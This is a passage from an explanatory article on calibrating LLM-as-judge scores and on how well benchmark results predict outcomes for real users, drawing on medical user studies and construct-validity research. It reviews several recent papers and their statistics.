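Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Five systems answered the prompts. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions. Three others used the same model with a different random seed, an altered prompt, or instructions to confuse and mislead the user. The fifth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels.

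The researchers tried 25 combinations of sample size and label share, with 50 random repeats of each. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the raw judge scores never contained the true average. A public sample of the data, reanalysed in *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), shows why. Across 480 of the base system's replies, the judge's average score was 0.840 and GPT-5's was 0.754. An ordinary 95% interval around the judge's average would run from about 0.83 to 0.85, well above 0.754.

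With calibration, the intervals contained the true value 93.9% of the time, or 95.6% when the calibration took reply length into account. To achieve this, the intervals also had to allow for error in the calibration, which was based on a small sample. In settings where the researchers treated the calibration as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time.

The coverage figures leave out the deliberately unhelpful system, for which the calibration failed. Its average residual was −0.31, so the calibrated scores overrated it by almost a third of the scale. The other three systems passed the test. On 20 prompts in Sood's sample, the judge scored the unhelpful replies 0.54 lower than the base system's, but GPT-5 scored them 0.65 lower. The base system probably gave few replies that bad, so the calibration would have had little data at the lowest scores.

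The test detected this system's shift, which is reassuring, but a shift of 0.31 is easy to detect. A company is more likely to face a new version that is slightly worse than its scores indicate.

### Ranking accuracy and cost

With labels for 5% of the base system's replies and all the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Averaged over all the settings, the figure was 92%, or 94% with reply length included. Using the raw judge scores without any labels gave about 91%. Calibration therefore greatly improved the estimates of each system's level but the ranking only slightly.

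The ranking figures include the unhelpful system, which appears in four of the ten pairs. If every method ranked those four correctly, accuracy on the other six was about 85% for raw scores and 90% for the best calibrated ones. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because two systems differed only in random seed.

Labelling every reply from all five systems with GPT-5 would have cost $55. Judging every reply and labelling only 5% of the base system's replies cost $4.05, about 14 times less. For a single system, the saving was 8.8-fold. These figures exclude labels for the residual test. At the same prices, 200 test labels for each of the other four systems would add $1.76 and reduce the five-system saving to between nine- and tenfold.

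The saving depends on reusing one calibration for several systems. If a company has to label replies from every version anyway, the judge helps only by making those labels go further. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, show that combining labels with recalibrated AI predictions gives an estimate at least as precise as the labels alone, given enough data and provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. How much precision it adds depends on the correlation *r* between the calibrated scores and the labels. When judge scores are plentiful, *n* labels are worth about this many labels without a judge:

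*n* / (1 − *r*²)

In Sood's sample, the raw scores correlated with the labels at 0.39. If the calibrated scores correlated no better, 100 labels with the judge would be about as useful as 118 labels without it. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be about as useful as 526.

The correlation was low partly because the judge gave the same score, 0.85, to 61% of the replies. A calibration based only on the score has to give all of these the same value. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for comparing two replies than for measuring how good each one is. In 49 comparisons of replies to the same prompt, the judge gave both replies the same score 23 times and was right in 22 of the other 26.

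However, much of that success rate comes from comparisons with the unhelpful system. The judge was right in all 18 untied comparisons that included that system, but in only 4 of the other 8. Eight comparisons are too few to show that the judge was guessing, but they are little evidence that it can tell similar systems apart by comparing single replies. Averaging its verdicts over thousands of prompts can still reveal a small difference, as long as its errors don't favour one system.

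### A test with code

Landesberg and Narayan's method has also been tested with reference labels that came from running code rather than from a language model. The researchers had five systems attempt 257 short programming problems, some of them several times. GPT-4o mini estimated the chance that each program would work, and the reference label was whether the program passed its tests.

The calibration was fitted to GPT-4o with ordinary instructions. For two GPT-4o versions with different prompts, it reduced the typical error in the estimated pass rate by 18% with 49 labels and by 60% with 244. It failed the residual test for a version told to write faulty code (average residual −0.28) and for GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge (average residual −0.065).

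The result for GPT-4o mini is closer to what a company might encounter, because nobody had designed that system to fail. The researchers blame the judge's preference for its own work. It may also be that GPT-4o mini was weaker at programming than the system used for calibration, passing 81% of the tests compared with 87%. Scores for the same programs from another company's judge could have helped to separate the two explanations. In either case, the calibration overrated the system, and the test detected this even though nobody knew the cause.

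### Errors that cancel out

An average residual of zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose half of a support agent's tickets are about refunds and half are about fraud. If the calibrated scores are 0.10 too low for refund replies and 0.10 too high for fraud replies, the residuals average zero and the version passes. The estimated average is correct for that mix of tickets. If fraud later makes up 80% of the tickets, the estimate will be 0.06 too high, even though neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

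Afrin and Shihab give a more extreme example. A judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. These probabilities are accurate on the original task but reversed on a new one, where 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scoring ones. On both tasks, half of all answers are correct and the average residual is zero. But on the new task, a company that sent high-scoring answers to customers and low-scoring ones to staff for checking would send customers mostly wrong answers and staff mostly correct ones.

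The remedy is to test the residuals separately for different ranges of scores and types of ticket, which takes more labels. If a company divided 100 labels equally among ten groups, and the residuals in each group had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error within a group would be 0.08, so an error of 0.10 could easily go unnoticed.

### Shifts too small to detect

Even the overall average can be hard to check with a small sample. In the illustration, 100 labels were enough to detect an average residual of −0.08. With 25 labels and the same average, the 95% interval would run from −0.18 to 0.02, and the version would pass.

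The next table shows roughly how large a shift has to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Labels from the new version | Shift detected in 80% of tests |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.05 |
| 1,250 | 0.02 |

The researchers recommend 50 to 200 labels for each system. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, an earlier description of the software, suggests 40 to 60 for periodic checks that a calibration still holds. Samples of this size would catch a version like the unhelpful one but often miss a shift of 0.03, which could reverse the order of two versions that differ by 0.02.

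Failing to find a shift is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A company could instead decide in advance how large an error it can tolerate, and pass a version only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. In the current software, a test can pass, fail or be "inconclusive", and a calibration counts as unchecked until someone tests it on the new version.

A test of any size can miss some faults. Landesberg and Narayan note that the software cannot check whether the labelled replies were a random sample, or whether the judge and its criteria stayed the same. If a support company used satisfaction ratings from customers who chose to respond, the sample might over-represent unusually pleased or angry customers.

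### Testing or refitting

When labels are scarce, it may be better to use them to fit a new calibration than to test the old one. Afrin and Shihab studied thirteen judges on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, coding and summarising. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers compared applying a calibration fitted on a different task with fitting a new one to 16 labelled answers from the new task.

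The experiments used two simple calibration methods. Temperature scaling adjusts how confident the judge's probabilities are, while Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. The table shows how often each method made the judge's probabilities worse than the uncalibrated ones, in 448 transfers between tasks with eight small judges.

| Method | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
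|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's abstract compares the 9% with the 34%, which exaggerates the benefit of the new labels because the methods also differ. For temperature scaling alone, the improvement from 13% to 9% is small and well within the uncertainty. New labels mattered much more for Platt scaling. The study had only 40 answers per task, so the result for any single transfer is noisy.

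Reusing a calibration from another task was riskier with better judges. Among four larger models, whose raw probabilities were already more accurate, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading commercial model in the study, showed the same pattern, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 new labels never harmed its probabilities. Results from one such model aren't conclusive, but they are a reason not to assume that an old calibration is safer with a better judge.

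Afrin and Shihab also devised a formal test that rejects a borrowed calibration only when the data show with high confidence that its error exceeds a chosen limit. Because of that requirement, the test detected just 13% of the calibrations whose error exceeded the limit in simulations with 1,024 labels. It is much more conservative than the residual test, so this figure doesn't apply to Causal Judge Evaluation.

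### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels in a different way, for judges that pass or fail each reply. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labels, then correct the pass rate with a standard formula:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

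Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If 20% of an agent's replies are good, the judge passes 42% of all its replies, and the formula gives (0.42 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.20. If 90% are good, the judge passes 84%. Without the correction, the pass rate is 22 percentage points too high for the poor agent and 6 points too low for the excellent one.

Whether to use this correction or a calibration depends on what is likely to change. As with the veterans' diagnoses, what a score implies about a single reply depends on how common good replies are, so a calibration can become wrong when that proportion changes. The judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that proportion, but they can change if the new version writes differently, as in the earlier example of a judge that was stricter with the new version.

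Causal Judge Evaluation compared the approaches on 9,999 pairs of replies for which people had chosen the better one. When the calibration sample resembled the test data, the paper's method gave intervals about nine times narrower than the error-rate correction did. Changing the proportions in the calibration sample from about half to 30% or 70% put the method's estimates off by 0.14, while the error-rate correction stayed nearly unbiased. The residual test could reveal an error that large, provided the company had labels from the new context.

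Other teams correct different features of a judge's scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches the distribution of a judge's scores to that of people's scores, so a score at the judge's 80th percentile becomes the score at people's 80th percentile. This can correct scores that cluster near the top of the scale, but the judge and people may still give high scores to different replies. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that modelling each judge's bias with five human-labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%. This was half the error of the best combination of 14 models, probably because a vote cannot remove a bias that most of the judges share.

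### When the reference is another language model

The Chatbot Arena experiment used GPT-5's average rating as the "true" average. The coverage of about 95% shows that the method can use a cheap model to predict the ratings of a more expensive one, but not that either model's ratings match people's. Both models came from OpenAI and rated replies under the same instructions, so they may favor the same styles. If both overrate polished but wrong answers by 0.10, the residuals will average zero and the test will pass.

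Wedge pressure and LVEDP pose the same problem as measures of preload, since a stiff ventricle can raise both. More labels from GPT-5 would not help, because the company would need a reference whose errors have different causes, such as people, program tests or customers' later behaviour. Landesberg and Narayan now describe the experiment as "not human validation".

They also tried the method on HealthBench, a set of AI replies to health questions that physicians graded against written criteria. Across 29,511 grades, GPT-4o mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. After calibration with 5% of the labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the overall result from all the physicians' grades.

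This is better evidence than agreement with GPT-5, but it comes from a single run on existing labels and does not show whether the calibration would hold for a new system. An earlier description of the software, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, reported that the two judges differed by up to 73 percentage points on some categories of criteria. An accurate overall average therefore does not guarantee that the calibrated scores are accurate in each category, which could matter a great deal if one category covers emergencies.

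Physicians' grades are not health outcomes either. Landesberg and Narayan say the method measures quality offline, and they recommend using it before an A/B test, not instead of one. A support company could use the seven-day outcome as its reference label, but it would have to release a new version to some customers to collect that label for it.

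## Studies comparing benchmark scores with results among users

Even a judge that matched physicians' grades perfectly would grade only the model's replies. A patient using a model also has to describe the problem first and decide what to do afterwards. Researchers have tested how much these steps matter by giving the same medical tasks to language models alone and to people using them.

### Ten medical scenarios

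For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

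Participants in three groups had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
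| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% in each group | Under 44.2% in each group |
| Control group | A little under half | No significant difference from model users |

According to the paper's abstract, people using models did no better than the control group. They were significantly worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

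The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. A response counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to match. For the course of action, where everyone gave a single answer, accuracy fell much less, from an average of 56% for the models alone to about 43% for their users. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason than real patients to take care over their answers, though they had a written description to work from, which real patients lack.

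### Where the correct answers were lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their results when tested alone, so part of the loss happened before the model gave its advice. Of 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of these. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

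Participants also left out some correct conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

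For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real participants. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it.

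### Dividing a gap of 61 points

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used these data to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and its use contributed to the gap. They treat the gap as a sum:

*R*deployment − *R*benchmark = Σ*Γ*ₐ

Here *R* is performance, and each *Γ*ₐ is the change from dropping one assumption of the benchmark. The analysis started from the models' average of 95% for naming conditions and dropped the assumptions one at a time.

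| Test | Correct | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written scenario in a single prompt | 95% | |
| Patient-written query in a single prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient-written queries in a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The last figure is the remainder after subtraction, so it includes every other difference between the tests, such as any advantage the models gained from longer lists. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, the same team's summary for general readers, attributes all 30 points to whether patients act on the model's answer, but the calculation cannot establish that. The remainder is also approximate. It would be nearly 35 points using Bean and colleagues' own count, in which the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations.

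Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the split depends on the order of the steps. For example, if doctor-written queries had scored 80% in a conversation, putting the conversation step first would attribute 15 points to the conversation and 16 to the patients' wording, instead of 19 and 12. The total would still be 31 points.

That total changes if the participant's decision is counted first. Raman and colleagues' conclusion that changes to benchmarks can close only about half of the gap therefore depends on the order. In their figures, participants kept 34 of every 64 correct answers, or 53%. If they had kept the same share of the correct answers that the models gave to doctor-written prompts, about 50% of their final answers would have been correct. People's use of the answer would then account for 45 points of the gap, and the wording and the conversation together for 16. The even split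 is one of several that fit the same data, and it rests on one study with ten scenarios. Raman and colleagues present it as an illustration of the method.

### Assumptions that conversations can test

Raman and colleagues sort a benchmark's assumptions by the data needed to test them. *Task assumptions* concern the conversations themselves, such as who writes the queries and whether the model can ask for more information. Evaluators can test these by checking whether the prompts and responses in a sample of real conversations have the same distribution as the benchmark's. *Outcome assumptions* concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the user follows the advice and whether following it helps, so evaluators cannot settle them with conversation data, however realistic.

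Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested the assumption that a model is given all the information it needs for its task. The study involved no users. It used the hospital records of 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain, each of whom had one of four conditions. In one version of the test, the model received all the information needed for a diagnosis. In the other, it received only the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans. Three models based on Llama 2 diagnosed 59 to 68% of patients correctly when given all the information, and 11 to 13 percentage points fewer when they had to request it.

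Because both versions used the same patients, the fall is a fairly clean estimate of how much the benchmark's assumption of complete information raised those models' scores. The models are now long out of date, and data rules prevented the researchers from testing any from OpenAI or Google, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Raman and colleagues propose *BenchmarkCards* to make a benchmark's assumptions visible before anyone relies on its scores. The benchmark's designers fill in the card once by answering factual questions about how the test works. Anyone considering the benchmark for a particular use then notes whether each answer also holds for that use. The table summarises their card for the medical scenarios and adds the equivalent questions for a support agent.

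| Question | Models tested alone | Does it hold for patients? | Equivalent for the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own | Are the test tickets in customers' own words? |
| Is the information complete? | Yes | Partly, as patients leave things out | Do the tickets have the same gaps as live ones? |
| One prompt or a conversation? | One prompt | No | Can the agent ask the customer questions? |
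| Whose decision counts? | The model's | No, patients decide | Does the customer have to carry out the solution? |
| What is the measured outcome? | The correct answer | No, the result depends on what patients do with it | Does a correct reply prevent further contact? |

The first three questions concern task assumptions, and the last two concern outcome assumptions. The card has no place to record the direction of the error, unlike the clinical list of validity conditions for wedge pressure. In this example the score is too high on every row, but a score can also be too low. A customer who can correct the agent's misunderstanding in a second message may get a better result than a single-prompt test would predict.

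A card also doesn't show how large an error is. To estimate this, Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages, loosely modelled on the phases of drug trials. Evaluators first measure how much performance drops on a sample of real conversations and address any large drops. They then identify which outcome assumptions existing research can't settle, and test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials. Developers can sometimes change the product until an assumption holds, for example by adding reminders that make patients more likely to follow the advice.

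Raman and colleagues answer the possible objection that all this takes too many resources by saying that testing the task assumptions requires only a few samples. That seems optimistic, since the calibration experiments described earlier suggest that 50 labelled replies would often be too few to detect an error smaller than 10 points. The team also acknowledges that it has not yet validated the cards, so it is unclear whether they lead to better decisions.

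### Favourable opinions and better-targeted tests

Assumptions about outcomes can be wrong even when a model's users and expert reviewers are pleased with it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patient visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker interviewed each patient, drafted a care plan, and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently. Afterwards, the physician graded the health worker's draft and revised plans without being told which was which.

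After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, and in 95% they said that the model had helped them provide better care. Academic doctors who reviewed the notes of 59 patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. For the same 59 patients, the physicians at the clinic found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Across the 450 patients in the main comparison, they found a drop of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 2.

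As a further check, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them, to see which of the health workers' orders would have found disease.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Patients tested under the first plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
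| Patients tested under the revised plan | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |

Cutting malaria tests was reasonable, since few patients had the disease. But the feedback did not direct the extra tests to the right people. It led to 27 more anaemia tests, and one was positive (4%). The researchers found a higher rate by screening broadly. The difference may be due to chance, since there were so few tests, but there is no sign that the model was good at identifying who had anaemia. The share of cases in which patients would have received the wrong treatment for the three conditions barely changed.

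The health workers were also poor at filtering the model's advice. The recommendations they followed brought the plan closer to the physician's 58% of the time, compared with 53% if they had followed all of them.

Raman and colleagues cite this study as a case where favourable opinions were a poor proxy for better decisions. The evidence for this is less clear for the academic doctors' opinions than for the health workers'. The researchers chose the 59 patients because the clinic physician had seen serious problems in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans, so the sample was not random. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose treatment the academic doctors thought more valuable than the clinic physicians did. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic physicians, who had met the patients,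 may have had good reason to doubt that the treatment would succeed. The researchers could not check which explanation was right because, for ethical reasons, no patient received care based on the model's feedback.

A larger trial in Kenya did follow patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts rated the notes of officers with the model more highly, and those officers had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients.

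After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the model, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Five fewer would be a worthwhile gain, since there were only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients to prevent. The trial therefore does not establish whether the better notes meant better health, and the reviewers' ratings alone could not have answered that question.

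### Whether benchmarks can still rank systems

A score that greatly overstates what users will achieve may still identify the better of two models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It turned 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, into conversations. Paid participants answered some of the questions alone and others with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

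Tested on their own, the two models differed by 25 percentage points. With users, GPT-4o's lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. The benchmark ranked the models correctly on average but exaggerated the difference. Participants sometimes noticed mistakes in the models' reasoning, and the weaker model made more mistakes. If leads usually shrink this much, a company choosing between two models that differ by 2 points on a benchmark has little reason to expect its customers to notice the difference.

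Two models of very different ability are also easy to rank. In Bean and colleagues' study, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when the models worked without users, followed by GPT-4o and then Command R+. Among users, GPT-4o had a slight lead over Llama 3, well within the margin of error, and Command R+ was again last. Three models are too few to show whether the benchmark order is reliable.

Better benchmarks can close part of the gap between benchmark scores and users' accuracy. MMLU is usually scored by making the model reply with only the letter of its answer, and these scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points. When Chang and colleagues let the model reply freely and extracted the answer afterwards, the average difference fell to 10 points, at little cost and without any users. The new scores still only weakly predicted which questions people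 would get right, with a correlation of about 0.45 across questions.

Chang and colleagues improved a user simulator by training it on some of their real conversations, which raised its correlation with people's accuracy on other questions by more than 0.2. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study had no such training, so their failure doesn't rule out simulation. But developers need to collect conversations with real users before they can train a simulator this way.

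The gap also depends on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. Medical students can probably describe a case more completely than most patients and recognise a good suggestion. A benchmark's assumptions may therefore hold for professional users but not for the public.

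The three models that Bean and colleagues tested are now more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better on the scenarios when tested without users. The researchers consider it unclear how much of that improvement would reach users. The comparison of GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-8b suggests that some of it would, perhaps only a fifth to a third. A newer model might also improve users' results in ways that exams such as MedQA don't measure, for example by asking better questions. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues expect that medical chatbots will need to do the same.

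## Validity checks when the target cannot be observed

The doctors who revised the ten medical scenarios could agree on a right course of action, so researchers could tell when a model or its user was wrong. AI developers also want to measure qualities that have no agreed answer to check against, such as reasoning ability, harmlessness or good judgement. A support company can wait a week to see whether a customer writes again, but waiting won't reveal how much compensation a late delivery deserved.

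Evaluators who cannot observe a quality directly can still check whether a score behaves as a good measure of that quality would. For example, clinicians distrust a wedge pressure well above the lowest pressure in the pulmonary artery, even though nobody has measured the pressure in the atrium. A wedge pressure that passes this check may still be wrong.

### Construct validity

Psychologists study traits that nobody can measure directly, such as openness to experience. They call such a trait a construct and infer it from indicators like survey answers. A measure has construct validity to the extent that its results are good evidence for claims about the construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to benchmarks and distinguish several kinds of evidence:

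- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct.
- Predictive validity: scores predict later performance.
- Convergent validity: scores correlate with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: scores correlate less with measures of different constructs.

Only predictive validity requires data on the performance that matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates convergent and discriminant validity with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. Both sets of scores should correlate less with scores on a history quiz than with each other. If all the benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the scores may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks, and there is little evidence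 for a separate mathematical ability.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, who also led the study of the medical scenarios, worked with 28 other expert reviewers to study how benchmark designers handle construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out irrelevant articles, leaving 522. From these, the reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark measured, how its designers chose the tasks, and how they scored and interpreted the results.

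| What the designers did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Designers took all their test items from readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%. This can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. For example, examiners who set a no-calculator mathematics exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

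The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524). The review does not cover benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. The counts measure how designers justify their benchmarks rather than how well the benchmarks work. A benchmark whose designers never defined reasoning might still rank models correctly by reasoning ability.

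Bean and colleagues end the review with eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, exclude other skills from the score, and choose representative tasks. They should acknowledge the limits of reused data, guard against test items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, and analyse errors. They should also argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

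The paper applies these checks to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. A model must read, reason and calculate to solve them, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Scoring a model's formula instead of its final number would keep calculation errors from affecting the score. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the original questions in training. The reviewers consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school math, but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning in general.

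### Correlations between benchmarks

Researchers can test convergent and discriminant validity by running many models on many benchmarks and examining the correlations between scores. But larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores in mathematics and history could rise together across models because both depend on size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages because both depend on age.

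Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac that ran into this problem. Across 591 models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such factors are often stand-ins for model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

model size → capabilities → benchmark scores

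In the statistical model, an AI model's size helps to predict each capability, and each capability helps to predict scores, with some allowance for measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model had no dominant general factor and described the data better, by the usual statistical criteria, than one that ignored size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method based on size. But size may not fully explain a general factor. It explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, so other differences between AI models, such as the quality of their training data, may also have affected scores across benchmarks. Predicting one benchmark from others also does not show whether any of them predicts how well an AI model does useful work.

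*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of these benchmarks may be invalid, or their designers may have had different but reasonable ideas of the concept, and the correlations are consistent with either explanation. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, had the opposite problem, often correlating as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability.

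The researchers also found that benchmarks with similar formats sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept, so agreement can come from a shared method.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is often the only one of its kind in companies' reports on new models. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks. This is plausible, since BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short passages, and a model that reads more carefully will get more of them right. A company that reports a higher BBQ accuracy may therefore have improved how well its model reads without making it less biased.

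### Price, scope and income tests

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate what people would pay for a public good, such as a cleaner river. They ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, but have no market price to check the answers against. Over several decades, they have developed tests of whether the answers are at least credible. Alexander and Kling (2026) apply these tests to language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

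The researchers used a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each of six models advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would tax it yearly for five years. The researchers varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, the household's income from $35,000 to $200,000, the size of the improvement, and the area it covered. They asked each question ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes.

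Economic theory doesn't say what the policy is worth, but it does predict how the votes should change:

- Price: the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.
- Scope: a policy should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Cleaning up a whole region, for instance, should be worth at least as much as cleaning up only the household's own watershed. A distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own.
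- Income: a richer household should be willing to pay more.

For the scope and income tests, the researchers measured a policy's value as the lowest tax at which a model voted yes less than half the time.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the price test, voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even when a household with an income of $75,000 would have to pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the watershed was distant, but voted yes at almost any price when it was the household's own. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes less often as the tax rose, falling to 0% and 8%, respectively, at $3,000.

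These two also passed every scope and income test that the researchers could score. In five of eight comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o assigned a lower value to the whole region than to the local watershed within it. The next table shows some of the values estimated from a curve fitted to the votes, for a household earning $75,000, alongside averages from the people who took the original survey.

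| Yearly value of a one-level improvement | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Over $3,000 | $936 | $2,524 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People surveyed | $316 | $165 | $300 |

The people surveyed also valued the whole region slightly less than their own watershed, though the difference is within the margin of error. Alexander and Kling hold the models to a stricter standard than the people surveyed because an adviser who recommends paying less for the whole than for a part of it has made a mistake, whatever the client prefers.

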